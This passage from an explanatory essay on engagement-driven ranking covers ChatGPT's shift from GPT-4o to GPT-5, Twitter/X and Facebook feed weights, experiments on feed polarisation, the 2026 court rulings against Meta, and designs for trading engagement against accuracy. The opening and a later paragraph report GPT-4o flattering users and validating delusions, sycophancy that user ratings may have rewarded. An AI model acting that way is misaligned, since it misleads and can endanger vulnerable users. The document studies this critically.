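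In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users found the new model cold. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". This lets people who want frank answers get them, but it also lets those most drawn to flattery choose a warmer version.

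A year later, in October 2026, the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they were wrong. Users will sometimes give a thumbs-down to a correct answer that contradicts them, so OpenAI would have to accept lower ratings on some replies or give those ratings less weight.

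## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

OpenAI added several rewards together to train GPT-4o, so the result depended on the weight of each one. Weights matter in the same way in a social media feed, where a post's score is typically a weighted sum of predicted actions. With w for an action's weight and P for its predicted probability, the formula is:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + w(share) × P(share) + …

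Actions that signal dislike, such as reporting a post, have negative weights. The sum can also include predicted *dwell time*, the number of seconds a user will spend looking at a post.

### The weights at Twitter and X

Twitter published its weights in spring 2023, before it became X that July. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that no major platform had done so before. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X published its working weights again on 13 August 2026.

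| Predicted action | First version, 2023 | Revised version, 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | 75 | – |
| Copying the link | – | – | 20 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | – | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | – | −369 | −234 |

The first column follows *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The second combines Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* with a list in ideasmarkit's *Twitter Ranking Factors & Process 2023* (2023). Most of the 2026 figures come from JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer used AI to help read the code.

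Twitter halved the weight on replies soon after the first release. A change like that can reverse the order of two posts even if every prediction stays the same. In this invented example, one post is meant to provoke an argument and the other gives useful advice.

| | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score, reply weight 27 | Score, reply weight 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 4% | 1% | 3% | 0.84 | 0.44 |
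| Advice | 30% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.66 | 0.45 |

The user is more than seven times as likely to like the advice, but the argument ranks first under the original weights because it is twice as likely to get a reply. The advice ranks first once the reply weight falls below about 14.7. The engineer who sets the reply weight therefore also affects how many arguments people see, whether or not anyone at the company intends it.

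The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have already done. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as many users concluded in August 2026 after dividing the weight for reports (234) by the weight for likes (0.5). JOPR explains that reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. If the model predicts a 0.01% chance that a user will report a post, the score falls by about 0.023, which a 5% chance of a like offsets.

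The 2023 formula counted opening a post and staying for at least two minutes, but not pausing on it while scrolling. Narayanan approved of this, because people can't help looking at some things they would never choose to share. The 2026 formula adds 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing. Taken at face value, this means thirty predicted seconds add as much to a post's score as a 24% chance of a like.

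X then multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, and the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also reorders the top posts for variety. Of a few thousand candidate posts, 50 remain after scoring and about 35 reach the user.

Published weights are limited as evidence. Twitter withheld its trained models and the data behind them to avoid exposing users' private behaviour, so outsiders could not work out why a given person saw a given post. A later version uses a large model called Grok to make the predictions. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers that version's code less transparent than it first appears.

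The weights also change often. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 a few months later, in four steps, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. X has also begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and according to its published description, predicted replies don't count towards such a post's rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because one switch is missing from the public code.

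### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook made the best-known change to its feed's ranking weights in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people, especially friends and family, over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

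Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported on the change in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), using internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied. Comments and original posts had been declining, and staff worried that people might eventually stop using the site. Facebook measured the success of the change with a points system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment or message 30. The company adjusted these points according to how closely the people were connected.

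Under that system, long comments from four people produced 120 points, more than likes from a hundred people did. The total was the same whether the four were congratulating a friend or insulting each other.

Facebook's researchers warned that false, hostile and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change in ranking had pushed them towards attacks. One party in Poland estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%. This is the party's own estimate, and parties have other reasons to attack each other. But an experiment on readers would miss this kind of effect, because it comes from writers changing their posts in response to the score.

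Staff proposed several remedies, including no longer boosting posts that the model expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook made this change for posts about politics and health. According to an internal account of a meeting in April 2020, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it to other topics if doing so would materially reduce meaningful social interactions.

The angry reaction is a simpler case because Facebook eventually changed its weight and studied the effect. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction as five likes. One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation,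 hostility or low-quality news.

In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to four times that of a like. In 2020 it cut the weight of all the reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set anger to zero. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and disturbing content but were just as active. The company had apparently been showing people more of this content for almost no gain in engagement. Outsiders have only the documents' summary of that test, but it is still better evidence than the warnings because it compares what people saw before and after a known change in one weight.

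Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. It also said it worked to reduce the spread of content that gave people bad experiences, including posts with an unusual share of angry reactions. In its first point, Facebook was responding to the accusation that the score made countries more divided, but the documents show only that staff connected the score to worse content.

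### An audit of Twitter in February 2023

Outside researchers can compare what a ranked feed shows with what the same person would have seen without ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for 806 Twitter users in the United States in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed, which is what Twitter's chronological feed would have shown.

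Each participant then rated about twenty posts in random order, without being told which feed a post came from. For each post, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see similar posts. For political posts, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the participant's political opponents or allies. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance. Using GPT-4's labels for the posts instead of the participants' gave similar results.

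The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Political posts in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile towards the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and 0.08 better about their own side. Posts in the ranked feed overall made readers a little happier as well as angrier, so the ranking amplified emotion in general, but anger the most.

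The last row of the table gives the clearest evidence that engagement and *stated preference*, what users say they want to see, can differ. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet participants liked its posts only slightly more overall, and they liked its political posts less. In terms of the earlier formula, the correlation between the score and what people wanted seems to have been weakly positive for posts in general and negative for political ones.

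Twitter's ranked feed could include strangers' posts, while the chronological feed contained only posts from accounts the person followed. Some of the difference between the feeds may therefore come from where Twitter found the posts rather than how it scored them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a few weeks under one owner.

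Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a newer study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. They surveyed 715 X users about their values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each user's values with the posts in their two feeds. The ranked feed was more likely to show posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

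### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same posts. They gave each post 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, then kept the ten highest. These posts were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and they made people happier.

The new feed's drawback was that it reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing posts by the reader's opponents. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side, because people had mostly asked not to see attacks on themselves. People also felt no better about their opponents with the new feed than with Twitter's.

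A different pool of posts might produce a different result. The researchers had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, and Twitter had selected half of those for engagement. Some participants might have welcomed polite posts from the other side if the pool had included any. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted posts by favouring the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

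Part of the improvement in mood also follows almost automatically from the survey's design. The same people reported in one survey which posts they wanted and how those posts made them feel, and someone who has just said that a post made them angry is unlikely to say they wanted it. A platform would have to predict these answers for posts that nobody had rated, and it would make mistakes.

### Do the effects last?

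How someone feels just after reading a post may be a poor guide to their opinions three months later. In the largest test of lasting effects, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned more than 40,000 consenting adults on Facebook and Instagram to keep the usual ranked feed or switch to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. They describe the experiment in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

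The chronological feed considerably changed what people saw, and they spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Meta's ranking used signals other than engagement, including some meant to demote unreliable sources, and a chronological feed removes those too.

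The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation over issues, dislike of the other party or political knowledge. In a companion experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), many of the same researchers removed reshared posts from people's feeds. People saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their attitudes again barely changed.

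These results are strong evidence against a large, quick effect of ranking on an individual's politics, but weaker evidence about its effect on society as a whole. Everyone else on Facebook still had a ranked feed, so politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently, and the Polish party's attack posts would have appeared in both feeds. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a 2024 letter to *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. The ranked feed may therefore have contained less misinformation than usual for part of the experiment.

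For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more active and moved towards conservative positions on which policies mattered most, on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and on the war in Ukraine. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch significantly changed party identification or how much people disliked the other side.

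The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people chose to follow. The ranked feed showed people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations, and people began following conservative activists they saw there. They kept following them after the ranking was switched off, so the ranked feed still affected what they saw in the chronological one. If that is right, the Facebook and Instagram experiment may have missed an effect because it only moved people off a ranked feed. Most of them had used one for years, and three months without it would not undo their choices about whom to follow.

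The two experiments also differ in platform, year and owner, so the explanation remains a hypothesis for Facebook. The X result cannot be attributed to engagement alone, because the experiment measured the effect of X's whole ranking system, and predicted engagement is only one component of it. The code that Twitter released in 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by a factor of two to four, and other parts of the system may also have favoured some accounts.

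Later trials slightly changed how people felt about their opponents by demoting hostile posts, but they left the engagement score in place.

### Effects on mental health

The large experiments on mental health have tested leaving a platform altogether. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate either Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Compared with people who deactivated for only one week, Facebook users improved by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and Instagram users by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

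That is a small average benefit, though the effects on some people may be larger. It also reflects the combined effect of everything a platform does, from ranking and notifications to messages from friends. The participants were adults, whereas the courts have mainly considered children.

### The verdicts of March 2026

Two American juries ruled against Meta within days of each other. One, in Los Angeles, found Meta and Google-owned YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people and failing to warn them. It awarded $6 million to a plaintiff named Kaley, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

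The New Mexico jury decided a narrower question, whether Meta had broken a consumer protection law by misleading young users about the risks of its platforms. According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury estimated that 75,000 people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them, or would have stayed away had they known. It chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The verdict doesn't establish that ranking by engagement damages health.

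The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, took up that issue in a second trial, held without a jury. The state argued that the platforms were a *public nuisance*, a legal category that traditionally covers problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. In August he agreed, finding that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement, that these features harmed teenagers, and that the platforms contributed significantly to a mental health crisis among the state's young people.

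Narayanan, who had analysed Twitter's formula in 2023, testified that Meta used engagement-maximising recommendations for all users, including teenagers. A Meta presentation from June 2023 stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms". Narayanan said that Meta could optimise for other goals, such as education or safety, ask users more often what they valued, and measure value over longer periods. In his view, the system would get better at those goals with data, as it had with engagement.

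The most serious example is Instagram's recommendation of accounts that a user is likely to engage with. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that this works just as well for someone whose interest is little girls. An internal document from June 2019 reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. An accurate prediction of engagement can still produce a dangerous recommendation, because it does not account for what the adult wants from the child.

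### What the judge ordered, and what he refused

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion in May (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*) and $953 million in June (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*).

He also ordered changes to the platforms for five years. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, a Reuters report, lists restrictions on notifications, tighter controls on adults who contact minors, and safeguards for AI chatbots. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, also report a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day. The limit would mainly affect the heaviest users. Evidence at the trial showed that the top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users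 spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook. The measures apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal.

The state had also wanted changes to the recommendation systems themselves. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that the judge did not order them because he thought doing so might conflict with the First Amendment and federal law. The federal law is Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post. News From The States also reports that he repeatedly cited both as limits on what he could order.

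The refusal came even though the state had built its case to avoid Section 230. The New Mexico Department of Justice says it deliberately challenged Meta's own conduct in designing its products, rather than suing the company as a publisher. The state won on the facts with this approach but did not get the ranking changed. Teenagers in New Mexico may eventually spend less time on Instagram and get fewer notifications, but the order of the posts they see would still depend on predicted engagement.

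Some critics think even this order goes too far. Mike Masnick, who calls Meta a terrible company, objected in Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026) to a judge making design decisions. DRG News (2026) reported that before the second trial, Meta had warned it might withdraw its services from New Mexico if the court imposed impractical demands.

### Does the science support the findings?

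As part of its defence at the second trial, Meta argued that it had not interfered with any public right comparable to clean air or water, and that young people in the state also used other platforms. The judge accepted the second point as fact but still held Meta responsible for its share of the harm. He noted that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram, and that Snapchat is the main platform for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate images.

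Many researchers have a more basic objection, that the evidence doesn't show social media causing the decline in young people's mental health. In a 2023 report, which Meta put in evidence, the US National Academies concluded that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in *Nature* in 2024 that studies have mostly found no, small or mixed effects, and that young people who already have mental health problems may use social media more.

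Some of the court's evidence is open to this objection. In a 2023 state survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, and 25% more likely to have attempted suicide. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the heavier use or the problems came first. This one also covered social media in general, so it can't separate the effects of Instagram from those of TikTok, or the effects of ranking from those of anything else.

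The state's expert Zachary Ward used the same survey, adjusted for other factors it recorded, and combined it with published research. He estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17, and 21% of those with any mental health concern, had at least one concern that they would not have had without social media. The two figures imply that nearly half of all children in that age group had at least one concern, so his definition of a concern must be broad. The estimates also depend on whether the adjustment removed every important difference between heavy and light users, which nobody can check from the survey alone.

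The court also heard from the psychologist Jean Twenge, who testified that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people who cut down in experiments become less lonely and depressed. The deactivation experiment found an effect in the same direction, but in adults it was far smaller than Ward's figures suggest for children. Teenagers may be more vulnerable, as the court found, or Ward's estimate may be too high.

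The law did not require the judge to settle the whole scientific dispute. *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the judge considered Meta responsible for its contribution to the crisis even if there were many other causes. That reasoning applies only if Meta did contribute, and the evidence that social media as a whole contributed is much stronger than the evidence that ranking by engagement did. The court considered infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications, visible like counts and recommendations together. None of the evidence in its findings compares teenagers with a ranked feed to similar teenagers with an unranked one.

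### Settlement, California's law and the European Union

Meta faced a federal trial in Oakland the same month, in a case that 29 states had brought. On 26 August it settled, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026) and to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram (Scripps News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in teen social media addiction*, 2026). The settlement ended the trial before a verdict, so it did not resolve the scientific dispute.

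A California law bars companies from giving children algorithmic feeds without a parent's consent. Google, Meta and TikTok asked a federal judge to block it, and in August 2026 he refused for a second time. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told the companies that algorithms predicting what users will find "interesting" are not protected speech. That view is in tension with Biedscheid's worry about the First Amendment, and higher courts may have to decide between them. The law removes personalised ranking for some users instead of changing the score. Based on the results from Facebook and Instagram, a chronological feed may reduce time spent and incivility while showing more content from unreliable sources.

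The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not depend on profiling the user, and to assess and reduce the risks their designs create. In February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the act through addictive design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had not properly assessed the harm to users' wellbeing and disregarded warning signs such as how long children used the app at night. TikTok called this account of its platform false and said it would contest the findings.

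A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer. If the Commission confirms it, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and change its recommender system, the remedy that the judge in New Mexico declined to order.

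## Adding other content properties to the choice

If the Commission makes TikTok change its recommender system, the company's engineers will have to decide how properties other than engagement should affect which videos people see. They have three main options. A *weighted sum*, like those at Twitter and Facebook, can include the property as an extra term. A *filter* removes every candidate below a threshold on some property, and the system then picks the most engaging of the rest. A *constrained optimum* sets a target for a property's average across everything the system shows, and the system then gets as much engagement as that target allows.

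### Three designs and one set of candidates

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether yesterday's rice is safe to eat, and the system scores four replies for engagement and accuracy. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate reply | Predicted chance of an answer | Predicted chance that every claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Frightening story, with a question | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Exact time limit, with a question | 0.58 | 0.70 |
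| General rule, with a question | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| General rule with its exceptions | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Choosing by engagement alone would select the frightening story. Adding accuracy with a weight of 0.3 selects the exact time limit, which scores 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.79. An accuracy threshold of 0.8 removes both the story and the time limit, so the general rule with a question is chosen.

Suppose many users ask the same question and the company wants an average accuracy of at least 0.8. The constrained optimum is to show the time limit to about 65% of them and the rule with its exceptions to the other 35%. The average chance of an answer is then 0.52, compared with 0.47 under the filter.

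The system finds this policy by scoring each reply as r + λa, where r is engagement, a is accuracy and λ is the *multiplier*. This is a weighted sum in which the accuracy target determines the weight. The operator raises λ while average accuracy is below the target and lowers it while accuracy is above. Here λ settles at about 0.62, where the two replies tie. Near the optimum, raising average accuracy by one percentage point lowers the chance of an answer by about 0.62 points. In real traffic, the candidates differ from prompt to prompt, so the system can use one λ for all prompts and rarely has to choose between tied replies.

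No weight would make the weighted sum pick the general rule with a question. It picks the story at weights below 0.1, the time limit between 0.1 and 0.62, and the rule with its exceptions above 0.62. If the company lowered both the threshold and the target to 0.7, all three designs would pick the time limit.

The designs also fail differently. In a weighted sum, high engagement can make up for a likely error, much as user approval may have made up for flattery in GPT-4o. The constrained optimum meets its target on average, but 65% of users get a reply with a 30% chance of a false claim. Meeting a target only on average may be acceptable for tone or variety, but not for advice that could make someone ill. A filter applies to every reply, as Nextdoor's rule about copying phrases exactly did, but it ignores differences in accuracy above the threshold, so here it selects a reply with an accuracy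 of 0.85 over one with 0.99. A company can combine the designs by filtering out serious failures and weighting everything else.

### The price of a filter

If half of sixteen candidates pass a filter, and passing is unrelated to engagement, the system picks the best of eight instead of the best of sixteen. The winner's expected engagement then falls from 1.77 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.42. (If each candidate passes or fails independently, the number left varies and the average is 1.40.) For a chatbot whose replies have an average score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the winner's expected score falls from 0.64 to 0.61. The company could recover the loss by generating 32 candidates, which would take more computation.

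The amount of engagement lost by filtering replies for accuracy changes if accuracy and engagement are correlated. The next table assumes that the two are jointly normal and that the more accurate half of replies pass the filter.

| Correlation between accuracy and engagement | Expected engagement of the best of eight that pass |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.90 |
| −0.3 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 1.42 |
| +0.3 | 1.62 |
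| +0.5 | 1.71 |

A filter reduces engagement most when engagement and accuracy are negatively correlated, but that is also when selecting on engagement alone reduces accuracy most. With a correlation of −0.3, choosing the most engaging of sixteen outputs lowers accuracy by 0.53 standard deviations, as calculated earlier. With the filter, accuracy rises by about 0.65 instead. Compared with using no filter, the company gives up about 0.6 standard deviations of engagement and gains nearly 1.2 of accuracy.

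Sometimes no candidate passes. If each candidate has a 50% chance of passing, this happens in 6% of batches of four but almost never in batches of sixteen. With a 10% chance, it happens in 66% of batches of four and 19% of batches of sixteen. The real rates may be higher, because a difficult prompt can lead the generator to make the same mistake in every reply.

The system can then draw more candidates, but the user has to wait, and new draws won't help if they all share the error. It can instead show the candidate with the highest accuracy score, or a prewritten reply such as "I don't know." The worst option is to go back to the most engaging candidate, because that removes the protection on the prompts where the generator fails most often. The problem is easier to handle in a feed, which can show fewer posts.

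### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of such a change on a real feed, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025. They studied 1,256 X users in the United States during the summer of the 2024 election campaign. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their feed to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of them.

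The experiment lasted ten days, and nobody's feed changed for the first three. After that, one group saw flagged posts much lower in their feeds, and another saw extra flagged posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

| Effect compared with control | Flagged posts moved down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to flagged posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
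| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The changes in warmth are about as large as the average change over three years in the United States. But both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The effects on anger and sadness no longer showed up in the survey after the experiment. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

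Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. However, participants liked a smaller share of posts when the system moved hostile ones down (4.15%, compared with 4.96% in the control group). The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, an account of the version in *Science*, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. A small loss of engagement therefore seems more likely than none.

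The filter calculation suggests why the loss was small. Flagged posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, so hostility and engagement were barely correlated within political content. Posts of similar appeal could therefore replace the hostile posts that were moved down.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, two outside experts generally praised the study but warned against generalising from a short experiment in a heated campaign. One of them, Daniel Gayo Avello, added that the study included only people who used X in a web browser and were willing to have their feed changed.

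### Five other rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test of five new ranking methods, three chosen from a competition they held and two of their own. Their browser extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The analysis covers 9,386 people, including a control group.

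The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The table shows each method's effect in standard deviations.

| Ranking method | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|
| Raise posts with constructive language, such as compassion or reasoning | Not significant |
| Do the same, and lower insults, attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
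| Show posts that contradict stereotypes of the two parties | Not significant |
| Show political posts likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five methods, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. Stray and colleagues consider the 1.5-point change similar to the 2.11 points in the earlier X experiment, but that figure measured only warmth towards the other party.

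The researchers planned to examine ten main outcomes. If the tests were independent and none of the methods worked, at least one result would be significant at the 5% level about 40% of the time. The drop in polarisation is more believable than that suggests, because the estimates for all five methods were in the same direction. General trust in other people also rose slightly, but wellbeing, empathy between the parties, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

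People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If X had already been showing people whatever kept them there longest, a ranking designed for another purpose should not have increased their time there. Nobody knows why X differed, as Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges.

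The new rankings also made people's experience slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on a survey of good and bad experiences on social media. Most of the decline came from adding news and from contradicting stereotypes. The method that lowered insults and outrage reduced polarisation almost as much as adding news did, without making people's experience significantly worse.

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking. They could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for a few thousand participants. The Polish party turned to attacks after Facebook's change, which suggests that writers respond to a score. But writers could also learn to fill hostile posts with wording that a classifier rates as compassionate.

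### Rewarding approval from both sides

The method used to find posts that appealed to both parties is an example of *bridging-based ranking*, which rewards approval across groups that usually disagree rather than overall popularity. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 45% of each approve of another. The first has the higher average, 50% to 45%. A bridging score might multiply the two rates, which gives 0.09 for the first post and 0.20 for the second. Using the lower of the two rates would also rank the second post higher.

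Stray and colleagues had a language model judge whether an average Republican and an average Democrat would each find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. CNetS, a research centre at Indiana University, used real reactions instead. Its competition entry ranked posts by both how positively people responded and how politically varied those people were.

Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections to posts, uses the same idea to choose which notes to show. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that Twitter's researchers found notes supported by a more varied group of raters to be more helpful and better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those with a one-sided audience.

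In the six-month experiment, however, the method based on appeal to both parties had no clear effect on polarisation, and its users spent less time on X. The study was too small to show that this method worked less well than the other four methods. Bridging also rewards agreement rather than accuracy. A correct report of corruption in one party may get little approval from that party's supporters, and would then rank below a post about dogs that both parties' supporters like.

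### What platforms have found

Platforms have run longer tests of other signals than outside researchers can. Cunningham and colleagues held a one-day workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven major platforms, and compared the participants' experience with public statements and leaked documents. Most of the platforms' data remain private, so readers often have to rely on what participants said.

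Many participants had found that posts with higher predicted engagement were of lower quality, especially in politics and health. But they also believed that giving weight to quality often keeps users for longer, and two experiments suggest why a company might miss this:

- Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. After a month they were more active, and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active.
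- YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or similar to tabloids. After three weeks people watched 0.5% less. After three months they watched more than the comparison group.

Platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks. A test that short would have favoured the wrong choice in both cases.

Platforms also ask users about individual posts, for example whether a post was worth their time. Few people answer, so a model predicts the answers for everyone else. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers. If both were normally distributed, picking the post with the best prediction out of sixteen would raise the real answer by only 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.77 for a perfect prediction. Milli and colleagues built their alternative feed from real answers, so a platform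 that relies on predictions should expect less improvement than they found.

A weak prediction can still help when a platform uses it on millions of posts. Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts in 2020, and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. The wording of a survey question matters, though, because people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry.

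Broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation usually change by less than 0.05 standard deviations in tests lasting one to six months, and the six-month experiment's result fits that pattern. Participants had more success with narrow problems. One platform found it could reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but found it quite difficult to raise general wellbeing.

### When the safety score is wrong

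A score for accuracy, quality or safety is also a proxy. Stray and colleagues had to drop a classifier for nuance because it mostly measured comment length. They dropped others, including one for profanity, because these classifiers flagged too many constructive posts.

Picking the most engaging candidate can make a filter's errors worse. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies contain a false claim, and these are also its most engaging replies. A filter catches 80% of them, so 2% of all replies are false and still pass. A system that picks the most engaging of sixteen replies will then show a false one 28% of the time, compared with 81% without the filter. The filter reduces how often users see false replies by about two-thirds, which is less than its 80% success rate suggests.

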